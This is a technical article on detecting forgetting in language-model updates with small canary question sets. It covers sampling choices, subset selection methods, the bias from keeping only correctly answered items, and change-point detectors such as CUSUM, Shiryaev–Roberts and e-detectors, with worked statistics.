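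The excess comes from taking a maximum. A measured drop is the real drop plus the sampling error in the earlier score minus the sampling error in the later one. Among thousands of pairs of scores, the largest measured drop will usually come from a pair whose earlier score was too high by chance and whose later score was too low. These errors would cancel out in an average over many pairs. Smaller sets have larger sampling errors, so they produce a larger excess. De Lange and colleagues describe the sampling as uniform "per evaluation", which suggests that they drew new items for each test. If so, their small sets were noisier than a fixed canary set of the same size would be.

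The same bias affects average forgetting, because that metric measures the loss from the best past score. Suppose a model's accuracy stays at 90% all year and it answers 200 fresh questions each week. The best of its 52 scores will be about 189 on average. When it next scores its usual 180, it will appear to have lost about 4.5 percentage points, almost as much as the feared loss. The bias is smaller on a fixed set, because question difficulty no longer varies, but any remaining scatter still raises the best score.

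### Watching many tasks at once

Testing 50 canary sets in one evaluation round produces more false alarms, just as testing one set every week for 50 weeks does. If the sets are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%, and the average number is 2.5.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of sets, so that each one has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the round at or below 5% even if the sets are not independent, which they probably won't be, since a single update can disturb many tasks together. But the alarm line then lies 3.09 standard errors below zero instead of 1.645. To keep an 80% chance of catching the five-point fall, each shared set needs about 540 questions instead of 220, or 27,000 over all 50 tasks. If the sets stay at 200 questions, the chance of catching the loss in a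 given set drops from 77% to about 24%.

A method that needs fewer questions is to screen every set at a 5% false-alarm rate and retest only those that raise an alarm, using fresh questions. If the false alarms were due to bad luck in the choice of questions, only 5% of them would recur in the second test. The chance of any false alarm in the round would be about 12%, and the retests would need two or three extra sets. But a real loss would have to be caught twice, and if each test catches it 80% of the time, both will catch it only 64% of the time.

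Developers can also pool the lost and gained items from all the sets. With 10,000 questions and 9% of answers changing, they could detect an overall fall of about 0.75 points. Pooling works well for an update that does slight damage everywhere, but not for one that damages a single task, because a five-point fall in one set out of 50 lowers the pooled score by only 0.1 points.

### Which questions to include

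A random sample represents each kind of question in proportion to how common it is, so its score estimates accuracy on the task as a whole. But it is poor at detecting forgetting on rare kinds of question. If a kind makes up 1% of the task, a random set of 200 questions will contain two of that kind on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Even with two in the set, a model that completely lost the ability to answer them would score only one percentage point lower.

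Stratified sampling divides the task into groups and samples from each one. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that Perlitz and colleagues proposed for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. It takes an equal number of questions from each part of a test, so every part is included. The overall score then weights small and large groups equally, unless developers reweight it by how common each group is.

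A canary set can cover a group and still have too few questions to detect a moderate loss in it. Splitting 200 questions among ten groups leaves 20 in each. If no items are gained, a one-sided McNemar's test needs at least five lost items for a p-value below 5%. When losses and gains are equally likely, the chance that all four of four changed items are losses is 1/16, and the chance for five of five is 1/32. Accuracy in a group of 20 must therefore fall by at least 25 points before the test detects the loss.

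Rare but important cases, such as questions about drug interactions in a medical assistant, deserve their own set and a stricter rule, under which developers investigate any miss. If the old version answers all 20 questions in such a set correctly, an update that makes the model fail on 10% of these cases has an 88% chance of causing at least one miss. However, a single borderline answer can also trigger an investigation, so this rule is acceptable only for a few sets.

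Sample-size formulas do not help with parts of a task that the canary set leaves out. If a translation set contains no legal texts, the model can lose the ability to translate them without any change in its score. Developers also cannot rely on one task to reveal forgetting in another. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) studied training methods that use a few saved examples, called anchors, to limit changes that would harm old behaviour. A small Qwen3 model was trained on new questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, with anchors from the same test. With an existing method of this kind, accuracy fell on four of five other benchmarks. The anchors steered training and were not test questions, but the result shows that an update can harm abilities that the saved examples do not cover.

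### Choosing questions by how earlier models answered

Many public benchmarks are too large to run after every update, so researchers have looked for small subsets that give nearly the same score. Maia Polo and colleagues found that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions, to within about 2% on average.

One of their methods records which earlier models answered each question correctly. It groups questions with similar records and keeps the most typical question from each group. In the final score, that question counts in proportion to the size of its group. A more elaborate method uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. It estimates a set of abilities for each model, written θ, and two quantities for each question: α, which describes the abilities the question calls for, and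 β, which makes a right answer less likely as it grows. The chance of a right answer is then:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ + β))

After a new model has answered the selected questions, researchers can estimate its abilities and use the formula to predict its answers to the rest.

Both methods assume that questions which past models got right or wrong together will still follow that pattern. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that such patterns can change over time, and that grouping questions by past answers can be unreliable for a model specialised in one field. Forgetting is likely to cause this kind of change. Suppose one chemistry question represents 140 others because each earlier model got them all right or all wrong. An update could make the model fail many of the 140 while it still answers the selected question correctly.

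The methods also need results from earlier models. According to *Learning More from Less* (2026), these models must be diverse, and right-or-wrong records from only a few of them often contain too little information. A developer with a private task may have only successive versions of one model, which are unlikely to differ enough. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that random and stratified sampling avoid this problem because they need no earlier results.

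Random sampling may also lose very little accuracy. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared selection methods on 70 benchmarks, keeping between 2% and 50% of the questions. On the 44 text benchmarks, the average error was 3.47 points for random subsets and 3.65 for tinyBenchmarks. Their method, BestRand, had the lowest error, 2.92 points. It draws many random subsets, runs a few inexpensive models on a pool of questions, and keeps the subset on which those models' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool.

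Ling and colleagues designed BestRand to avoid the occasional random subset with a very large error. They attribute these errors to the similarity of today's models, which tend to find the same questions hard, so a subset that happens to be too easy is too easy for all of them. Such errors matter less for canary sets than for leaderboards, because if a subset inflates the scores of the old and new versions by the same three points, the difference between the scores is still correct. None of these experiments tested how well a subset detects a drop in performance after an update, so there is little reason yet to prefer an elaborate selection method to a random sample with a few planned groups.

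### The trap of keeping only right answers

If developers fill a canary set only with questions the current model has just answered correctly, since only those can be lost, the score tends to drop on the next run even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose they start with 200 candidate questions, and the model is certain to get 100 of them right but has a 50% chance on each of the others. On the first run it answers about 150 correctly, and the developers keep those. On the next run it again gets the 100 certain ones right, but only about 25 of the other 50, so the score falls from 100% to about 83%.

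More generally, if p is the model's chance of answering a given candidate correctly, the expected score on the kept questions is:

next score = average of p² / average of p

Here that is 0.625/0.75 = 0.83. The effect is smaller for a more reliable model, but it can still be as large as a real loss. In the running example, the 180 right answers might come from 160 questions the model always gets right and 40 it gets right half the time. If the developers keep only those 180, the model will get about 170 right next time, the same drop of ten answers that they fear.

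The score drops only once and then stays near the lower level. Developers can therefore discard the score from the selection run, test the reference version again on the kept questions, and use the new result as the baseline. This doesn't work for a model that always gives its most probable answer, because it will repeat all its right answers. The false loss then appears after the first update that changes its answers to questions it only narrowly got right.

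Keeping the questions the model got wrong as well solves the problem in both cases. The expected score on all 200 candidates is 75% on every run, because coin flips that turn out right balance those that turn out wrong. However, the set then includes some questions the model can never answer, which cannot help detect forgetting. If there are many of these, developers can ask each candidate question several times, drop only those the model always gets wrong, and then measure the baseline in a fresh run.

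A set of questions that the original model answered correctly can also lead developers to choose the wrong update. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model on medical exam questions, using their own protective method and eight anchors from CommonsenseQA. They varied how many of the anchors the original model had answered correctly, then tested the trained model on the remaining CommonsenseQA questions.

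| Anchors originally right | Anchors originally wrong | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 83.5% | 13.4% | 40.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 80.6% | 23.2% | 45.1% |
| 0 | 8 | 80.9% | 23.5% | 45.4% |

The mixture with eight right anchors does best, by 2.6 points, on questions the original model got right. It does worst over all the questions, by about five points, because the model corrected far fewer of its old mistakes. Each mixture had only one run, so the 2.6-point lead could be chance. The difference in corrections is more convincing, since all four mixtures with at least two wrong anchors corrected more than 20% of the old mistakes.

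## How does a change-point detector turn canary scores into an alarm?

A change-point detector converts each round's score into evidence for or against a drop in accuracy, adds it to the evidence from earlier rounds, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. CUSUM, the standard detector, needs the baseline accuracy and the lower accuracy that the developers want to detect. In the running example, it can detect a fall from 90% to 85% in about three weekly rounds, with a false alarm about once in ten years. These figures assume that every answer is an independent draw and that the baseline is correct.

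Testing each week's score on its own, instead of using a change-point detector, can miss a sustained drop in accuracy because each test uses only that week's score. Suppose 28 or more wrong answers out of 200 trigger an alarm, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. A stricter threshold would make these frequent false alarms rarer, but the test would still leave out earlier scores. If the model gives 27 wrong answers five weeks in a row, no alarm is triggered, yet a model with 90% accuracy has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of making 135 or more errors in 1,000 answers.

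### How CUSUM adds up the evidence

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace CUSUM to a 1954 proposal by the statistician E. S. Page. It measures evidence with the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an answer is at the feared accuracy and at the baseline:

evidence = log(probability at 85% accuracy / probability at 90% accuracy)

With natural logarithms, a wrong answer adds log(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 and a right answer subtracts 0.057, because log(0.85/0.90) = −0.057. Errors count for more because the feared loss would make them 50% more common, while right answers would become only about 6% rarer. For a round with w wrong answers out of 200, the evidence adds up to:

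evidence for the round = 0.4626 × w − 11.432

The 20 errors expected from a healthy model give evidence of −2.18, and the 30 expected after the loss give +2.45. The evidence changes sign between 24 and 25 errors, at an accuracy of about 87.6%.

The running total S starts at zero, and each round updates it:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + evidence(t))

The detector raises an alarm when S reaches the threshold, h. Without the restart at zero, good scores would push S far below zero and delay the alarm after a later loss. After 50 healthy rounds, S would be about −109, and if the model's score then fell to 85%, S would take another 45 rounds to return to zero.

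The table shows an invented run of scores in which the model falls to 85% accuracy just before round 5.

| Round | Wrong answers | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −3.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 21 | −1.72 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 31 | +2.91 | 2.91 |
| 6 | 27 | +1.06 | 3.97 |
| 7 | 34 | +4.30 | 8.27 |
| 8 | 29 | +1.98 | 10.25 |

With a threshold of 9.21, the detector raises the alarm in round 8, the fourth round after the loss. Round 6 contributes to the alarm even though it would have passed the weekly test.

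### Setting the threshold

The threshold controls false alarms through a simple property of likelihood ratios. If nothing has changed, the ratio for one answer averages exactly 1:

0.90 × (0.85/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.15/0.10) = 1

When the answers are independent, the product of their ratios also averages 1, so it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 10,000. A running total of h corresponds to a product of e^h. Each restart at zero begins a new attempt to reach the threshold, which succeeds with a probability of at most e^(−h) and takes at least one observation. In Wang and Xie (2022), *Sequential change-point detection*, this argument leads to the standard bound:

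average run length ≥ e^h

The detection delay depends on how quickly evidence accumulates after a loss. The average evidence per answer is then the KL divergence from the feared distribution to the baseline, which is 0.85 × (−0.0572) + 0.15 × 0.4055 = 0.0122. Dividing the threshold by this rate gives the approximate delay:

detection delay ≈ h / KL divergence

A threshold of 9.21, the natural logarithm of 10,000, guarantees an average of at least 10,000 answers, or 50 rounds, before a false alarm. The detection delay is about 750 answers, or just under four rounds. The guarantee is very cautious in this example. Wang and Xie also derive a sharper approximation, which puts the average before a false alarm at about a million answers.

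Updating the total after every answer makes it depend on the order of the questions. If the total starts at zero, 23 wrong answers in a row would trigger an alarm, even if the model got the other 177 right. Developers can avoid this by adding the evidence once a round, as in the table above. Each round then counts as one observation, so the bound is e^h rounds instead of e^h answers. At a threshold of 9.21, that is 10,000 rounds, or 192 years, so the developers can use a much lower threshold.

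The next table gives the guarantee and approximate averages for three thresholds, with one update of the total per round.

| Threshold h | Guaranteed rounds before a false alarm | Estimated rounds before a false alarm | Rounds to detect a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 20 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 4.61 | 100 | 500 | 2.6 |
| 9.21 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 4.5 |

The delays are longer than the formula gives, because the total moves by a whole round's evidence at a time and usually overshoots the threshold. For a single canary set, a threshold of 4.61 looks reasonable. With it, the alarm would have come in round 7 of the invented run, one week earlier than with 9.21.

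CUSUM with a fixed baseline also catches the slow decline that can get past an update gate. If a model loses half a percentage point of accuracy every week, the average evidence turns positive in the fifth week. Without chance variation, the total would pass 4.61 in the ninth week, when accuracy has fallen to 85.5%.

### What makes CUSUM optimal

CUSUM is trusted largely because of two proofs. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) looked for rules that detect a change quickly while rarely raising a false alarm. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, he compared all detectors whose average run length is at least γ, and judged each by its worst average delay across every possible time of change and every possible series of earlier observations. He proved that for large γ, no detector can have a worst-case delay much below log γ divided by the KL divergence, and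 that CUSUM comes close to this limit.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened the result by proving that CUSUM has exactly the smallest worst-case delay for any γ, if the threshold makes the average run length equal to γ.

CUSUM is slowest to detect a change that begins when its total is zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that any positive total gives the detector a head start. The delays in the table above all start from zero, so they are averages for the worst case. A loss that begins just after a healthy model scores low by chance tends to trigger the alarm sooner.

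Both proofs assume that observations are independent, the change is sudden and permanent, and the distributions before and after it are known exactly. Wang and Xie note that the delay formula also holds for some dependent data, if the average evidence per observation settles to a constant. But weekly canary scores may keep shifting, and the 90% baseline is only an estimate. The proofs therefore show that CUSUM is a good design for an idealised problem, but they don't guarantee the false-alarm rate of a real canary monitor.

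### What other detectors need to know

Several other detectors make different assumptions about the loss. All of those in the table need a baseline.

| Detector | What it needs besides the baseline | Losses it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | An alarm line | Large and sudden |
| Exponentially weighted average | A rate of forgetting and an alarm line | Small and lasting, or gradual |
| CUSUM | The feared accuracy and a threshold | Sudden and lasting, near the feared size |
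| Shiryaev–Roberts | The feared accuracy and a threshold | The same, but starting long after monitoring begins |
| Generalised likelihood ratio | A family of possible distributions and a threshold | Lasting, of unknown size |

The Shewhart chart dates from the 1920s and judges each observation on its own, like the weekly 5% test. A fair comparison with CUSUM requires similar false-alarm rates. With an alarm line of 34 wrong answers, the chart raises a false alarm every 650 rounds on average, while CUSUM with a threshold of 4.61 raises one about every 500. If accuracy falls to 75%, both nearly always raise an alarm in the first round. If it falls to 85%, the chart takes 4.2 rounds on average and CUSUM takes 2.6. If it falls to 88%, the chart takes more than 40 rounds and CUSUM about 16.

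CUSUM is slow to detect a fall to 88% because it is tuned to detect a fall to 85%. At 88%, the evidence is still slightly negative on average, so the total reaches the threshold only when several scores happen to be unusually low. Setting the feared accuracy to 88% shortens the delay for that loss from 16 rounds to 11, but lengthens the delay for a fall to 85% from 2.6 rounds to 3.3. The feared accuracy should therefore correspond to the smallest loss that would justify action. Developers who care about both small and large losses can run several CUSUMs at once, each with its own feared accuracy and a somewhat higher threshold to keep false alarms rare.

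An exponentially weighted average smooths the scores so that older ones count for less:

average(t) = λ × score(t) + (1 − λ) × average(t−1)

With λ = 0.2, the average has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about a third of the 2.1 points for a single score. Suppose the alarm line is three of these smaller standard deviations, or 2.1 points, below the baseline. A sudden five-point fall lowers the average by 1.0 point after one round, 1.8 after two and 2.4 after three, so it typically crosses the line in the third round. A smaller λ makes the average steadier and better at revealing small losses, but slower to react to large ones. At λ = 1, the method becomes a Shewhart chart. Wang and Xie describe an adaptive form of CUSUM that uses the average as a continually revised estimate of the level after the change.

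The Shiryaev–Roberts detector uses the same likelihood ratios as CUSUM but combines them differently. CUSUM looks for the single most likely starting time of a loss, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible starting time:

R(t) = (1 + R(t−1)) × likelihood ratio(t)

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R starts at zero, and an alarm threshold of A guarantees an average run length of at least A observations. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared Shiryaev–Roberts with CUSUM in a simulation where the average of a noisy signal rose by half a standard deviation. They set both detectors to an average run length of 1,000. CUSUM detected the change sooner when it came at the very start, which is the worst case for both, but Shiryaev–Roberts was faster for many later changes. Canary monitoring often begins with a version the developers have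 just checked, so later losses may be more common, but neither detector is better for all later losses.

Shiryaev–Roberts grew out of a Bayesian test that also takes into account how often losses occur. Suppose experience suggests that one update in 50 causes the feared loss, and the developers are sure the current version has lost nothing. After one round with 30 errors, the probability that a loss has occurred is 19%. A second such round raises it to 75% and a third to 97%. Developers may find this probability easier to interpret than a running total, but its accuracy depends on the assumed rate of losses, and few teams will have seen enough harmful updates to estimate that rate well.

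The generalised likelihood ratio detector does not need a feared accuracy. For every possible starting round, it finds the accuracy that best fits the scores since then and measures how much better it fits than the baseline. To detect only losses, developers can restrict it to accuracies below the baseline. After a single round with 50 errors, its evidence for a fall is 18.5, compared with 11.7 for CUSUM with a feared accuracy of 85%. But because it considers many possible losses, it needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. Wang and Xie mainly object that the computation it needs usually grows with the length of the record. That matters for a fast stream of data but is negligible for 52 scores a year.

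### How a sequential test differs from monitoring

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in the 1940s, uses the same evidence as CUSUM. Testing continues until the total reaches either an upper threshold for deciding that the model has suffered the loss or a lower threshold for deciding that it has not.

Suppose the developers want to know whether one version's accuracy is 90% or 85%, with a 5% chance of error either way. They set the thresholds at plus and minus log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The test needs about 220 fresh questions on average if the accuracy is 85% and about 240 if it is 90%. A test with a fixed number of questions would need about 470 for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that when answers are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer questions on average, whichever of the two accuracies is the true one.

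Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, so it is useful for checking a suspected loss with new questions but unsuitable as a permanent monitor. If it finds no loss in week 3, it will miss a loss in week 10. CUSUM behaves like a series of Wald tests with the lower threshold at zero, in which a new test begins whenever one finds no loss. It can therefore raise an alarm but cannot confirm that a model has forgotten nothing. A total of zero means only that the recent scores contain no net evidence of the drop it is meant to detect.

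### Watching many tasks at once

A developer with 50 canary sets can give each set its own CUSUM, but 50 detectors will raise more false alarms than one. Halme and Koivunen describe a correction that raises each threshold according to how likely that set is to suffer a loss. If all 50 are equally likely, every threshold rises by log 50, or 3.91. Guaranteeing an average of at least 100 rounds before the first false alarm in any set then requires a threshold of 8.52 instead of 4.61. The average delay in detecting a fall to 85% in one set increases from 2.6 rounds to 4.2. Monitoring 50 times as many tasks adds only a little delay because each set keeps its 200 questions and a persistent loss keeps adding evidence.

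Separate detectors are poor at finding slight damage to many tasks, because every total may stay below its threshold for a long time. For this case, Halme and Koivunen describe SUM-CUSUM, a rule that Mei proposed in 2010. It adds the running totals of all the sets and raises one alarm if the sum crosses a threshold. The restart at zero still applies to each set separately, so a good score on one task cannot cancel evidence of a loss on another.

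With 50 healthy sets of 200 questions, the sum averages roughly 10, and a threshold in the mid-twenties would rarely produce a false alarm if the sets are independent. If every task then falls from 90% to 88%, the average sum jumps to nearly 40 after one round, so the rule usually catches the damage immediately. But if only one task falls to 85%, it adds about 2.45 per round to a sum that already fluctuates because of the other 49 tasks. Detection takes about six rounds in that case, compared with 4.2 for separate detectors. A single update can disturb many tasks together, and the threshold for the sum should allow for that.

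In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, the best detector depended on how many streams changed. They monitored 100 streams of random noise and shifted the average of 1, 25, 50 or all 100 of them, keeping the overall strength of the shift the same, so each stream shifted less when more were affected. They set all six detectors to an average run length of about 1,000. When only one stream changed, the fastest detectors were those designed to ignore weak evidence that is probably noise. They lost this advantage as the change spread to more streams, and a form of CUSUM that estimates the size of the shifts from all the streams together became increasingly competitive. The generalised likelihood ratio was less sensitive to the number of affected streams, but specialised detectors beat it at both extremes.

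Developers seldom know in advance whether an update will damage one task or many, so it makes sense to run a separate CUSUM for each task alongside a combined one. Halme and Koivunen suggest a similar pairing of detectors for concentrated and widespread changes, though they leave its design and analysis to future research. Both detectors need slightly higher thresholds than they would alone, because either can raise a false alarm.

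Testing all 50 sets every week may cost too much. Halme and Koivunen describe a scanning rule for observing one stream at a time. The rule stays with a stream until its total triggers an alarm, but moves to the next stream if the total returns to zero first. If the budget covers only ten sets a week, developers can test the ten with the highest totals. So that the other 40 are not ignored for months, they can add a small constant to the total of every untested set each week. In simulations that the review cites, adding a small constant worked better than adding none, but there is no simple formula for the best value.

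The average run length may also be the wrong measure of false alarms when each alarm leads to work on one task. Developers may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms so far. If no losses ever occur, every alarm is false, so a strict 5% limit means that the chance of ever raising an alarm must be at most 5%, however long monitoring continues. Methods that meet this requirement raise their thresholds over time, so they can be slow to detect losses that begin late. A Bayesian version avoids this by limiting the rate averaged over the assumed times of change, but it needs an estimate of how often updates cause losses. Without one, a more practical choice is to limit the average number of false alarms per year across all the canary sets.

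## What if the baseline is only an estimate?

If the baseline is higher than the model's real score on the canary set, CUSUM can raise an alarm even if the model hasn't changed, because it counts the same gap as new evidence every week. If the baseline is too low, a real loss can go undetected. Developers can avoid both errors by running the reference version on the same questions and monitoring the difference, but this only measures change on those questions. A conclusion about the whole task must also allow for uncertainty from the choice of questions, which repeating the same questions doesn't reduce.

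### How an unchanged model sets off an alarm

Suppose the running example's 90% is exactly right for the task as a whole, but the 200 canary questions happen to be a little harder than average, so the model gets 28 wrong instead of 20. It always gives the same answer to the same question, and no update changes any of its answers. Every round then contributes the same evidence:

0.4626 × 28 − 11.432 = +1.52

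The running total passes a threshold of 4.61 in the fourth round and one of 9.21 in the seventh. If the questions had been new every week, the higher threshold would have produced a false alarm about once every 50,000 rounds.

Bad luck of this kind is common. The evidence is positive whenever a set produces 25 or more errors, so every such set eventually raises an alarm, although one with exactly 25 errors takes 35 rounds to reach 4.61. If the true error rate is 10%, the binomial distribution gives a 14.5% chance of at least 25 errors in 200 questions. A developer with 50 canary sets should therefore expect about seven of them to raise a false alarm eventually.

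A canary set that happens to be easy is also a problem, because it can hide forgetting. If the model initially makes only 14 errors, the ten-answer loss that the detector is meant to catch brings the total to 24. The evidence is still negative at that total, so the detector never raises an alarm. About one set in eleven is at least this easy.

The guarantee fails because of a condition that is easy to overlook. CUSUM's limit on false alarms holds if the likelihood ratio for each new round averages 1 given everything the developers have already seen. That is true in the first round, when the questions could turn out hard or easy. In the second round, the questions are the same, so a set that gave a ratio of e^1.52, or 4.6, gives 4.6 again with certainty. Averaged over all the sets that the developers might have drawn, the product of the two ratios should be 1, but it is:

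(0.85²/0.90 + 0.15²/0.10)^200 ≈ 240

After ten rounds, the developers have 2,000 answers but only 200 questions, so the standard error of their estimate for the task is 2.1 percentage points, the same as after one round. Treating the answers as independent would give 0.7.

### What exactly has fallen?

A monitor may test whether accuracy has fallen on the exact questions in the canary set, whether accuracy on the whole task is below a required level, or whether the new version is worse at the task than a reference version. Each claim is subject to different sources of random variation, and the same scores can support one claim without supporting another.

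Accuracy on these exact questions can be counted directly if the model's answers never vary. If the reference version made 28 errors and the new one makes 38, accuracy on these questions has certainly fallen by five points. The right baseline for this claim is 86%, whatever the model's accuracy on the task as a whole. Each round with 28 errors adds −1.75 to a CUSUM set to detect a fall from 86% to 81%. The total can't go below zero, so it stays at zero while the model is unchanged. If the model samples its answers, the error count varies somewhat at random.

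Accuracy on the task also depends on which questions the developers happened to choose. For 172 right answers out of 200, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 80.5% to 90.1%, which barely includes a true accuracy of 90%. Only more questions can narrow this interval.

Comparing two versions on the same questions removes much of this uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from whether the set happens to include the kinds of question that the update affected. Suppose an update changes 1% of answers across the task from right to wrong and another 1% from wrong to right. On a set of 200, the difference between the versions has a standard error of 1.0 points, compared with 2.1 for the accuracy of either one. If the update changes no answers, the difference is exactly zero. A claim about the training method, rather than this one version, would also need to account for the randomness of training.

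For most canary monitors, the most useful result is the comparison with a reference version. But repeating the same questions does not average out chance error, even in this comparison. If a version has lost nothing on the task but happens to miss three more of these questions than the reference, it will show a 1.5-point loss every week until another update changes its answers. A detector that adds up the weekly differences will eventually raise a false alarm unless its tolerance is larger than 1.5 points.

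Developers can partly restore the fresh-sample assumption by writing a larger reserve of questions and drawing a random set from it each week. If they draw 200 questions from a reserve of 2,000, the sampling errors from the draws are independent from week to week. An unchanged model's scores average out to its accuracy on the whole reserve, which estimates its accuracy on the task with a standard error of 0.67 points. Fewer than one in a thousand such reserves would be hard enough to make the running example's evidence positive on average for an unchanged model.

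The repair is only partial, because the choice of the reserve still involves luck and each question still comes up about five times a year. Drawing questions each week also adds noise. An unchanged model, which would get the same score each time on a fixed set, now varies by about two points from week to week. Developers can remove most of this noise by storing the reference version's answers to all 2,000 questions and comparing them with the current version's answers to the 200 drawn. If running the model takes little compute, it is simpler to ask all 2,000 every time.

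### Charts with an estimated baseline

Factory engineers have faced the same problem for decades. In Phase I, they measure a process they believe is working properly, and in Phase II they compare new samples with limits based on those measurements. A review by Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006), *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties*, notes that many studies of Phase II nevertheless assume the baseline is known exactly. Jones, Champ and Rigdon, in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, found that estimating the baseline can cause substantially more false alarms and make the chart less sensitive to real changes.

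The running example shows both effects, even with fresh questions every week. If the developers estimate the baseline from 200 questions, the standard error is about two points. Suppose they estimate 90% when the model's real accuracy is 88%. With a threshold of 4.61, CUSUM then raises a false alarm about every 16 rounds instead of every 500. If the real accuracy is 92% and the estimate is still 90%, a five-point fall takes about six rounds to detect instead of 2.6.

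More baseline data reduces the error. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), a paper on short production runs, recommends at least 100 groups of Phase I measurements when the false-alarm target is strict. With 25 groups, users should expect an average run length between about 24 and 31 when the target is 30. Collecting 100 weekly scores would take nearly two years, so a canary baseline has to be made more precise by adding questions instead of weeks. Reducing its standard error to half a point takes about 3,600 questions.

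Developers can also adjust the chart to allow for the error. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, resample the baseline data many times to see how far off the estimate might be. They then adjust the chart so that, with a chosen probability, it meets its false-alarm target given the baseline that the engineers actually measured. This suits a monitor that uses fresh questions, but on a fixed set a higher threshold only postpones the false alarm. With the unlucky set of 28 errors, tripling the threshold from 9.21 to 27.6 delays the false alarm from round 7 to round 19.

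Self-starting charts avoid a separate Phase I. Before each round, the developers estimate the normal level and spread from all earlier rounds. They compare the new score with that estimate and then add the score to the record. In 1987, Hawkins published a version of CUSUM that works this way. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (2017) applies the idea to quantiles, the values below which given shares of the data fall, and its chart can keep the thresholds calculated for a known distribution. According to *CUSUM ARL* (2019), a fully satisfactory self-starting CUSUM based on a specific distribution exists only for normally distributed data, but rank-based methods can work without assuming a distribution.

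Using ranks need not reduce sensitivity much. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) compares a rank-based chart, which can be used without knowing how widely the data vary, with an ordinary CUSUM for normal data, which requires that knowledge. It finds no substantial disadvantage to the rank-based chart.

A self-starting chart handles the unlucky canary set, because its baseline soon adjusts to 28 errors a week. But if the model's answers never vary, the estimated spread is zero, and a single lost item would count as infinitely strong evidence in a chart that divides by the spread. Developers would have to set a minimum spread by hand. A gradual loss also lowers the estimated baseline. A model that loses half a point a week is five points down after ten weeks, but only 2.75 points below the average of its earlier scores.

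### Allowing for doubt about the baseline

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, keep the baseline but raise an alarm only if the loss is clear despite the uncertainty. They calculate the highest error rate that the baseline data plausibly allow and the lowest current error rate that the new data plausibly allow. The rule is then:

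alarm if lowest current error > highest baseline error + tolerance

The bound on the current error comes from a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. Developers can therefore check the bound as often as they like. Ordinary confidence intervals do not allow this. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated an ordinary bound as new data arrived, and its false-alarm rate quickly exceeded the intended 10%. With their method, if each of the two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

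The tolerance lets the detector ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten points. The detector consistently raised an alarm only when the digits had been shifted or otherwise displaced, although people would probably find this the least troublesome distortion. When they added fog to photographs in a second experiment, only the thickest fog consistently did enough damage to cause an alarm.

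This caution requires a lot of baseline data. If the reference version made 20 errors on 200 questions, the upper end of the Wilson interval for its error rate is 14.9%. The feared loss raises the error rate to 15%, so it would be almost impossible to detect even with no tolerance. In a simulation with 1,000 baseline examples, Podkopaev and Ramdas found an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points. In the running example, that would lower the limit to 12.5%. Detecting an error rate of 15% would then take roughly 800 fresh answers, or four weekly rounds, and somewhat longer with a bound that allows for repeated checking.

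The method also assumes that the new examples are independent. On the unlucky fixed set, the lower bound on the current error would rise towards 14% as the same answers accumulated, and would eventually cross 12.5% even though nothing had changed. About one set in ten has enough errors for this to happen. A fixed set therefore needs an extra margin to allow for chance in the selection of its questions, and that margin must not shrink over time.

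*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) replaces the single baseline with a range of healthy behaviour. Each new observation multiplies the evidence so far by a factor. If that factor averages at most 1 for every healthy process, given everything observed before, an alarm threshold of 1/α guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. The observations may depend on one another, and their distribution may drift within the healthy range.

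Shin and colleagues illustrate this with eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They treated an average points difference of −1 or worse as the initial state and looked for an improvement to above +1. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

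A wider healthy range does not fix a canary monitor that tests the wrong claim. Suppose the developers count any task accuracy of at least 88% as healthy and still fear a drop to 85%. The unlucky set then adds 0.28 a round instead of 1.52, which delays the alarm from round 4 to round 17. The condition on the factors still fails, because after one round the developers already know that the next will have 28 errors.

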